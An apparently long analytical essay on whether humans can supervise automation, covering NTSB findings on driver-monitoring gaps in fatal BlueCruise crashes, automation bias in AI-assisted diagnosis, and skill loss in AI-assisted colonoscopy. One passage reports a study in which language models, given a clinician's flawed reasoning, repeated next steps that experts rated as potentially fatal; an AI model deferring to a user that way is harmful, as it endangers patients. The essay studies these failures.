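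Drivers usually respond more slowly when taking over from automation than when already driving manually. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. The averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers were slower if they had a phone in their hand or were looking at something else, and faster in urgent situations. A driver travelling at 70 mph who takes 2.7 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop before hitting a stationary vehicle only if alerted at least 4.9 seconds before the car would reach it at full speed.

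In many of these experiments, an alarm sounded when it was time to take over, but Level 2 drivers cannot count on one. They can't respond until they notice the danger themselves, so the experiments may make supervision look easier than it is.

Drivers can also watch the road and still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes a test-track experiment in which 76 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Near the end, the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag, and the automation did not respond. Although the researchers had told the drivers about the system's limits, 21 of them (28%) hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

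This is the most troubling result for anyone who wants people to supervise cars, because those drivers followed the owner's manual. It comes from one experiment on a closed track, where people may trust that nobody will let them get hurt. Still, a monitoring system that checks only eyes and hands would have classed most of these drivers as attentive.

### San Antonio

The cars in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes in early 2024 recorded where their drivers were looking, so the crashes show how such lapses happen on real roads. In San Antonio, the driver had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. Police saw no sign that he was drunk. He was driving at about 75 mph at a quarter to ten at night, following directions to a charging station, when he hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane.

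He had plenty of time to avoid the Honda. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda's position for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked hard would have needed about 3.9 seconds to stop. A woman ahead of him, whose car had no cruise control, came upon the Honda suddenly and changed lanes in time.

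Ford's driver monitoring system alerted the driver 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each time because he had looked away from the road for at least five seconds straight. In the last five seconds, he alternated between looking at the console (for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds) and the road (for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds). His glances at the road totalled one second, and each was too short for him to recognise a stationary car.

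The system classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds. Its timer reset whenever the system detected a glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2, spending 96% of the journey looking elsewhere without triggering an alert.

The NTSB concluded that the system should also add up short glances. It estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although part of the first long look must have come slightly before those 30 seconds. The recommendation is sensible, but a cumulative limit might not have alerted him any sooner. If the limit were ten seconds in any 30, the two long looks that triggered Ford's alerts would have reached it at about the time of the second alert.

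That second alert came early enough for him to stop, but the system had no way to make him keep looking. If it had required two continuous seconds of attention before clearing the alert, he would have had a much better chance of seeing the Honda.

The NTSB's finding of over-reliance is an inference, because people also look at navigation screens when driving manually, and the driver declined through his lawyer to be interviewed by the NTSB. But few people steering by hand at 75 mph would look away for five seconds twice in half a minute. Ford's notes of a conversation with the driver record him saying that "he was definitely paying attention to the road", and he may well have believed it.

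### Philadelphia

The Philadelphia crash had more causes. At 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old woman was travelling at 71 to 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and she had also used cannabis. Her car hit a Hyundai Elantra whose driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. Both other drivers died.

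For the last five seconds before impact, the monitoring system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen and classed her as attentive, with high confidence. A photograph from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her facing forward with a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, in her left hand near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators never obtained the phone. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but they would not show whether she was using an app.

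Investigators tested whether a phone could fool the system by having another driver hold one in that position, first upright and then sideways, in the same model of car. Each time he looked at the phone, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The camera is on the steering column and cannot see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The system did detect when he looked at markers just below the windscreen.

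The car's sensors did no better than its driver.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5 seconds | The Elantra could come into view, if no traffic was in the way |
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | The sensors tracked a moving vehicle ahead and to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | They registered no vehicle |
| 0.4 seconds | They detected a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with a confidence of 0 out of 5 |
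| 0.2 to 0 seconds | The software requested a collision warning |

Automatic emergency braking needed a confidence of 5. The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. Its driver then lost control and hit the barriers. The Genesis may have blocked the view of the Elantra for part of those five seconds. The car recorded sensor data for only the last two seconds before the crash, so the NTSB could not tell when the Genesis changed lanes.

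Speed made the task much harder. At 71 mph, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes hard needs about 3.8 of the five seconds to stop. A driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds has only 0.2 seconds to spare, and the Genesis could easily have eliminated that margin. At the 45 mph limit, the Elantra would have been visible for 7.9 seconds, and the slower driver would have needed 3.9 seconds to stop. The NTSB's view that an attentive driver had adequate time is therefore convincing at 45 mph but doubtful at 71.

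BlueCruise let her drive at that speed. The car's cruise control could follow posted speed limits, but drivers could use BlueCruise without that feature, and she apparently did. Even with it on, she could have set the car to 65 mph through the roadworks, since Ford allowed up to 20 mph over the limit. Drivers could also turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although neither of these two drivers had.

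This crash is weaker evidence than the San Antonio crash about whether ordinary people can supervise a car, because a drunk driver at 71 mph might have hit the Elantra without any automation. It does show that the monitoring system could not recognise drunk drivers, who are among the most dangerous. Ford designed it to detect distraction but not drunkenness or drowsiness. The car has a separate drowsiness detector, but it relies on variations in how the driver steers, so it cannot work when BlueCruise is steering.

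In both crashes, the car and the driver failed for partly the same reasons. A stationary vehicle on a fast road at night is hard for radar and cameras to identify with confidence, and drivers don't expect one. Supervision is most useful when the person easily notices what the machine misses, and these conditions made that difficult.

### Katy, Texas

Investigators need records like these because early accounts of a crash can mislead. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and went through the brick wall of a house, killing Martha Avila, who was 76. Four days later, The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026) reported that the driver had told sheriff's deputies an automated driving system had been on. His or her account suggested that the car had driven itself into the house.

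Tesla's head of self-driving software, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a different account on X. He wrote that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and had kept pressing it after the crash. Elluswamy had access to the car's data but also an obvious interest in blaming the driver, and outsiders could not check his account.

The NTSB's preliminary findings in July supported him. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it, according to the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). Shepardson (2026) reports in *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* that the car's data showed a fully pressed accelerator and a speed above 70 mph, on a street with a 30 mph limit. Prosecutors had already charged the driver with manslaughter, according to the local news site Covering Katy.

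Both accounts were partly right, since the system was on but was not controlling the car's speed. Anyone who in June counted the crash as a failure of self-driving would have been wrong on the evidence now available. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports this conclusion cautiously, and the NTSB marks its findings as subject to change. The findings do not explain why the driver pressed the accelerator. He might have mistaken it for the brake, which would raise the question of whether the car should have accelerated.

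In Philadelphia, the driver told police she had been going no faster than 64 mph, which was wrong, and the monitoring system recorded that she was attentive, which was probably wrong too. Investigators needed the airbag module's speed data, the photograph and their own experiment with a phone to work out what had happened. The case does not show that carmakers are usually right about their own crashes.

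### How cars check that the driver is watching

Older Level 2 systems check for hands on the wheel with a sensor that measures the small twisting force they apply. The car issues an alert if the sensor detects no force for a while. This method is cheap but is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hang a weight from the wheel or rest a hand on it while reading a message.

Drivers can also ignore the requirement for a long time. The first fatal crash with partial automation that the NTSB investigated happened in Williston, Florida, in 2016. Tesla's Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the journey and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

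Cameras are an improvement because they measure where the driver's eyes or head are pointing. If the driver keeps looking away, Ford's system first shows a message on the instrument panel, usually with a chime, then adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally slows the car to about 6 mph or stops it. Neither driver in the BlueCruise crashes got beyond the early alerts, because a brief look at the road was enough to turn the alerts off.

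The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which publishes safety ratings, has stricter criteria for cars that want its top rating.

| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Does not add them up | Must detect 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds for repeated short looks |
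| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Did not detect it | Must detect it |

These criteria address the weaknesses that the NTSB found in both crashes. The European Union has required new models to have cameras or similar systems that warn distracted drivers since 2024, and extended the requirement to all new cars in July 2026. The United States has no such standard.

The IIHS tests whether a system tracks the driver's eyes and head accurately, notices a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and detects attempts to cheat it, such as a weight on the wheel. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The NTSB notes that both the IIHS and Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its rivals, but this offers little reassurance because most of the rivals were rated poor. The IIHS and Consumer Reports also disagreed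 about some cars.

Ratings can measure whether a system detects a phone in a staged test, but not whether its drivers notice a stopped car sooner. No camera can detect whether a person looking at the road is thinking about it.

Stricter monitoring could also cause alert fatigue, as sepsis software does in hospitals. Good drivers look away from the road to check mirrors, blind spots and the speedometer, and a system that allowed only very short glances away would often interrupt them. Some might stop using the automation. That would do little harm if Level 2 has no safety benefit, but carmakers have a commercial reason to keep drivers using it.

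### Whether alerts change what drivers do

Drivers do respond to alerts, at least briefly. Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, which required hands on the wheel, received a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, according to the NTSB. The 14 volunteers had not used Autopilot before and drove about 12,000 miles with it. They usually touched the wheel soon after the first warning, and the number of warnings that escalated further fell by nearly two-thirds after the first week.

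Escalations fell, but the drivers may have learned only how quickly to touch the wheel. They received a warning every three miles, which suggests that they had not learned to keep their hands on it. Drivers will nudge the wheel if the system accepts a nudge. Ford's system similarly accepted a glance lasting a fifth of a second.

Some carmakers lock drivers out of the automation for the rest of the trip or longer if they ignore repeated alerts. The IIHS gives credit for this in its ratings. Locking drivers out is reasonable, since losing the system is a stronger incentive than a chime, and a driver who has lost it must at least go back to steering. But there is little evidence that lockouts make drivers more attentive on later trips, and they work only if the system detects the misuse. The Philadelphia driver would have kept her access as long as she held the phone in a position that did not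 trigger alerts.

Another approach is to leave the driver something to do. In some cars that require hands on the wheel, the driver and the software share the steering. The car lets the driver adjust its path easily and holds the centre of the lane less precisely, so the driver can feel that the steering is imperfect. The NTSB cites a 2024 study by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura in which this kind of steering kept drivers more engaged. This design applies Parasuraman and Manzey's account in reverse, by giving drivers a little more reason to monitor the steering, but it cannot help in a hands-free car.

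### The case for better monitoring

The best argument against pessimism about driver supervision is that carmakers have not yet tried very hard to make it work. Ford chose a timer that resets after 0.2 seconds and a camera position that leaves a blind spot above the wheel, and it could change both with existing technology. When the NTSB (2026) announced its findings, it called for stronger standards, better monitoring and limits on speeding, but did not ask Ford to withdraw hands-free driving.

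The car can also take over some of what people do badly. From September 2029, a new US standard will require most new cars to have emergency braking that responds to stationary vehicles at highway speeds, day and night. The NTSB calculated that a system able to avoid a stopped car at 62 mph would have cut the impact speed in the San Antonio crash from 74 mph to about 39, if it had begun braking at the same distance. According to a study it cites, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at the higher speed and less than 1% at the lower.

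This is a strong case for better brakes and monitoring, but a weaker one for hands-free driving. If monitoring worked perfectly, drivers would have to watch the road as closely as they do when steering, so they would lose much of the rest that makes the system attractive. Victor's study also suggests that some drivers would still crash while looking at the danger. Emergency braking helps drivers just as much when they steer for themselves.

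Experiments could settle much of this question. Researchers could lend people self-driving cars for several weeks, long enough for trust to build, and randomly assign them different monitoring rules. They could then bring the drivers to a test track and reveal a stationary dummy car that the automation ignores. A comparison group would drive manually with emergency braking available. If drivers under the strictest monitoring avoided the dummy car as often as the manual drivers did, that would be good evidence that people can supervise these cars. If they hit it even though they were watching it, stricter eye-tracking would not solve the problem.

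Carmakers could run the larger trial, because they can change the alerts through software updates. A company could randomly assign half its cars to the current rules and half to a stricter set, then count crashes that happen when the system is on or had recently been on. At Tesla's reported rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in collisions would need about 1.2 billion miles in each group, and somewhat more because each driver contributes many trips. No university could run a trial that large, but Tesla's customers in North America have already driven 4.4 billion miles with the system on.

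## Whether doctors catch the AI's mistakes

Doctors usually have more time than drivers to catch a machine's mistake, but that only helps if they use it. When a wrong suggestion looks plausible, they have little reason to look at the scan or the notes again.

### How a wrong suggestion becomes a wrong diagnosis

Suppose an AI suggests pneumonia for a breathless patient who actually has heart failure. The doctor may anchor on pneumonia, which means starting from that diagnosis and adjusting too little as other evidence comes in. The doctor may look for findings that fit, such as a hazy patch on the X-ray, and spend less time considering other causes. By the end, the doctor has their own reasons for the diagnosis and may feel that the AI had little to do with it.

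Psychologists call this form of automation bias an error of commission. The other form, missing something that the software did not flag, is an error of omission. If a program marks two nodules on a lung scan and both turn out to be harmless, the radiologist can easily feel finished with the scan and miss a third. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which incorrect prompts from computer-aided detection made readers miss cancers they had caught unaided. Omissions are probably harder for hospitals to discover, since there is no record of bad advice to trace them to.

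Doctors would miss some of these mistakes if the advice came from a human too. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but the researchers attributed them to an AI half the time and to an experienced radiologist the other half. The radiologists rated the supposed AI's advice lower, yet it misled them just as often. In both groups of doctors, accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower when the advice was wrong. However, doctors usually look at a case before asking a colleague, whereas software can show its answer before they look.

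In a study by Gaube and colleagues, 28% of radiologists got both of the wrongly advised cases wrong and 28% got both right. If every radiologist had the same even chance of catching each error, luck alone would put about 25% in each group. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem for the study's conclusion that some doctors are much more susceptible to wrong advice than others. A hospital could not use such a short test to identify the doctors who catch errors most reliably.

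### Trials that planted errors

Good software makes too few mistakes to study easily, so researchers add some. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, in which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wanted to. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

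Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set, an adjusted gap of 18.3 percentage points.

These averages include the three cases where both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about twice as large, or roughly 37 points for the top diagnosis. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the gap was probably even larger among the doctors who read the advice.

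The trial had no group without AI, and in the three flawed cases doctors received a wrong suggestion in place of a correct one. The gap therefore doesn't show how much worse they did than they would have done without AI. It also doesn't show that the AI course was useless, since everyone had taken it.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to work out why patients were struggling to breathe. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also trained models to be biased, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and these lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The loss was about four times the gain,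 so the two would roughly cancel out if one prediction in five came from a biased model.

The largest effects come from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate on a standard scale how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

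| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the mammograms on which the AI's advice was wrong. Very experienced readers did better in a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. The software marked harmless features as possible aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without the software but only 23% with it. The very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. The study had only nine readers, so it can't show that experts are immune to the software's mistakes.

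Planted-error trials measure how often doctors miss an AI's errors, but the harm to patients also depends on how often the AI makes them. If doctors accept half of an AI's mistakes, a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, like Dratsch's, misleads them in 150 of every 1,000 cases, and one that is wrong 1% of the time misleads them in five. But doctors who meet an error in every third case may grow wary, while those who go months without one probably check less, as drivers do. These trials contain more errors than a doctor is likely to meet in practice, and may therefore underestimate the share that doctors miss.

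### Mistakes in ordinary use

Results look much better when researchers do not alter the AI's answers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed lung samples with and without software. In 32 readings (0.6% of the total), they were less accurate after using the software, and they clearly adopted a wrong answer from the AI in only 12 of those. Improvements were more common.

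*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) provides the best evidence from routine care. It covers 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, which 389 radiologists read at a large hospital system. After the hospitals introduced an AI tool that moves suspicious scans to the top of the queue and shows an alert, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second.

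The doctors may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking its results. Their agreement with the tool isn't enough to tell which, because nobody independently established which patients had clots. Death rates hardly changed after they began using the tool, which is reassuring, but a few extra deaths from missed clots would be hard to detect among deaths from other causes.

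Doctors don't always learn from experience that an AI is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as either highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. Both groups responded equally, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the outcomes. Radiologists usually get much less feedback than these physicians did.

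The hospital data also don't settle whether doctors rely too much on the AI when it finds nothing. Radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans where it found no clot, but on only 84% of those where it found one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take this to mean that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But a gap like this would appear even if the radiologists ignored the AI, because most patients do not have a clot. The researchers cite a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for such tools. At those rates, if 15% of scans showed a clot, a radiologist who never made a mistake would agree with 98% of the AI's negative results and only 53% of its positive ones. To find out whether radiologists miss clots because the AI didn't flag them, a hospital would have to have a second radiologist read a sample of unflagged scans without seeing the AI's result.

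### When the doctor should have listened

Doctors also reject much good advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) describes an experiment in which 223 dermatologists classified pictures of skin lesions and could change their answers after seeing an AI's. They switched to the AI's answer in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer in 86% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. The AI raised their accuracy by only one percentage point.

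In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians were much more willing to change their minds. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own, and 96% of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104 cases and were right in only 33. Professors rejected it most often, and they too were usually wrong when they did.

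Over-reliance and under-reliance are hard to reduce at the same time. In the earlier example of a doctor working with a more accurate AI, only the AI was right in 18 of every 100 cases, and only the doctor was right in eight. If a hospital warns its doctors about AI errors and they become ten percentage points more likely to reject any suggestion, they avoid 0.8 errors per 100 cases but make 1.8 new ones. Encouraging them to trust the AI has the opposite effect, but this could do more harm than good if the AI's mistakes are the dangerous ones.

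To reduce both kinds of error, a remedy has to help doctors tell which suggestions are wrong.

### Asking for the doctor's answer first

In the doctor-first model, the doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, to guard against anchoring. Any difference between the two diagnoses then prompts the doctor to look again.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice does seem to protect right answers. The dermatologists and kidney specialists both answered first, and the kidney specialists almost never gave up a right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had pathologists estimate the share of tumour cells in a sample before they saw the AI's estimate. Wrong advice then overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 cases, or 7%. Dratsch's radiologists, who saw the suggestion along with the image, did far worse, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Time pressure did not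 make the pathologists give in to wrong advice more often, but it made their errors larger when they did. Right advice corrected only 29 of their mistakes, so on this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good.

Doctors who answer before seeing the AI's analysis can also become attached to their answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first, although their overall scores did not differ significantly. Answering first also took about a minute and a half longer per case when the researchers excluded doctors who had not followed instructions.

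The doctor's answer can also influence the AI's, as it did in that trial, and this does harm when the doctor is wrong. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published cases. They gave the models a doctor's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, and told them to do their own analysis. The models then included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, and GPT-4o almost 30 points less often. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that experts had rated as potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. Software that can't withhold the doctor's answer from the AI can at least tell it that the doctor is unsure, which recovered accuracy in the three models that Lopez and colleagues tested this way.

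Of the remedies here, having doctors reach their own answer before seeing the AI's does the most to preserve their judgement, because they have to form one. If the two answers differ, the doctor still has to work out which is right.

### Explanations and citations

Regulators have high hopes for explanations, because a doctor who can see the software's reasons can in principle notice when they are bad. For images, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the areas that most influenced the prediction.

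The conditions in Jabbour's experiment favoured this idea. Half of the clinicians saw heatmaps, and the biased models' heatmaps sometimes highlighted bones, which reveal a patient's age, instead of the lungs. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with the heatmaps, compared with 11.3 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Jabbour said "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating", but a heatmap shows only where the model found something, not why it mattered. A doctor who sees colour on the collarbone has to guess that the model is using bone density as a sign of age, and then decide that the prediction is worthless.

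Heatmaps add little to doctors' accuracy even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding heatmaps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Citations ought to help doctors catch the AI's mistakes, because a doctor can read a passage from a textbook and judge whether it supports the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), using 46 physicians and multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician first answered alone. They then saw an LLM-based assistant's answer with passages from its sources, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could revise their own. The physicians' accuracy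 rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Their response to the assistant depended heavily on what they thought of its citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

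A citation that seemed to support the AI's answer made physicians much more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians could not reliably tell which passages established it and which did not. Chanda and colleagues warn that a citation that only seems supportive may be more dangerous than none, because it makes a wrong answer look as if it had been checked.

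The physicians' trust in these citations was reasonable, however. When a citation seemed to support the AI in the disagreements above, the AI was right in 121 of 144 cases. When none did, it was still right in 50 of 75, but the physicians mostly kept their own answers. Altogether they rejected 61 right answers and accepted 17 wrong ones in place of their own, so under-reliance was a bigger problem than the false reliance in the paper's title. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have been right in about 87% of cases.

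Only 23 wrong answers had citations that seemed to support them, and the citations may not be why the physicians deferred to the AI. The physicians rated the cited passages after seeing the AI's answer, so those it had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously. A better test would randomly attach good, irrelevant or no citations to right and wrong answers.

### Confidence scores and traffic lights

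Another option is to display the probability of each AI output, which Dratsch suggested, according to RSNA. If the probabilities are well calibrated, answers marked 60% are right about 60% of the time, so doctors can check them more carefully than those marked 99%. But in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and still became less accurate when the AI was uncertain. Displaying probabilities also doesn't protect against wrong answers to which the AI assigns a high probability.

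The most promising result so far comes from using other AI models to judge the first one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to diagnose six cases with or without two extra cues. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1's six recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors.

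The first cue was a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, meant to give physicians realistic expectations. For the second, three LLMs from different families rated the accuracy of the recommendation in each case, and the physician saw their average rating as a number and a traffic light. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain, though the interval includes effects too small to matter much.

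The traffic light probably accounts for most of the effect, since the reminder was the same for every case and couldn't help physicians tell a good recommendation from a bad one. This is a guess, because the trial tested both cues together. It is also unclear whether the light made physicians think harder or whether they simply used it to decide which answers to reject. Either would raise their scores, but in the second case they would be relying on another machine rather than their own judgement.

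Planted errors may also make this remedy look more effective than it is. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models were not particularly likely to share them. But LLMs often make the same mistakes, as Zöller and colleagues found, so if one model misdiagnoses a rare disease, the others may well do the same. The light could then be green when the physician most needs a warning.

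If three other models can reliably detect a bad recommendation, a hospital might not need to show it to a physician. The software could withdraw it, or request another opinion only when the models disagree. This would separate the roles of the software and the physician more than it would improve supervision.

A follow-up trial could test how the light affects physicians by using cases that ChatGPT gets wrong without any tampering, including some where the other models wrongly agree with it. If physicians who see a green light on those cases do worse than physicians who see no light, they are relying on the light. If they do just as well, they are still checking ChatGPT's answers themselves, and the light would be much safer to add to a hospital's software.

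## Whether relying on assistance erodes skill

Doctors who rely on software may also become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for polyps while slowly withdrawing the camera. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the doctor can remove them during the procedure. Computer-aided detection draws a box around each possible polyp on the live video.

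Hospitals judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each extra percentage point in this rate to a roughly 3% lower risk of cancer between colonoscopies. It also cites an estimate that doctors miss about 26% of adenomas, which leaves plenty of room for assistance to improve detection.

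### What the software adds while it is on

Doctors find more adenomas during colonoscopy when they use AI software. In a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it (cited in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

Much of that gain comes from adenomas up to about 5 millimetres across, few of which would ever become dangerous. In the 22 trials that counted advanced growths, their detection rate rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. Doctors using the software also remove 11% to 39% more polyps that turn out to be harmless, according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. Shahnaz Sultan, who helped write the American guideline on these tools, said in a press release quoted by Patient Care Online (2025) that "AI is detecting easy-to-detect lesions".

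The gain is often smaller in everyday practice. Zhou's hospital, Stanford, tried the software for three months, saw no improvement in detection (40.1% with it, 41.8% without) and stopped using it. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, an observational study of about 17,600 colonoscopies, reported an adenoma detection rate of 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without, with no increase in detection of advanced adenomas.

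Guideline panels disagree about the value of computer-aided polyp detection during colonoscopy. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* makes no recommendation for or against it. The BMJ guideline *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) weakly recommends against routine use.

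The American (AGA) and BMJ panels had the same trials and computer model. For every 10,000 people examined with AI, the model estimated 11 fewer cancers, two fewer deaths and 635 more surveillance colonoscopies, or about 58 extra colonoscopies for each cancer avoided (The Hospitalist, 2025). The BMJ panel, taking the individual patient's point of view, considered the benefit small and uncertain and the burden likely. The AGA thought the evidence on cancer was too weak to decide. No trial has yet shown that the software prevents cancer, so the choice depends largely on how much weight a panel gives to the burden of extra procedures.

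### The Polish study

In late 2021, four Polish centres joined a trial in which AI software for colonoscopy ran automatically on some days and stayed off on others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked back at how well the centres' doctors performed without the software in roughly the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years of experience.

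| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same.

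The last row of the table shows that doctors using the software had a detection rate of 25.3%, lower than an earlier randomised trial would suggest. In that trial, the same product raised detection by about a fifth, so doctors who started at 28.4% might have been expected to reach about 34% with it. Something seems to have lowered detection whether the software was on or off. It could be a loss of skill, because even with the software on, the doctor still has to steer the camera and inspect every fold of the bowel. A change in the patients could also explain it.

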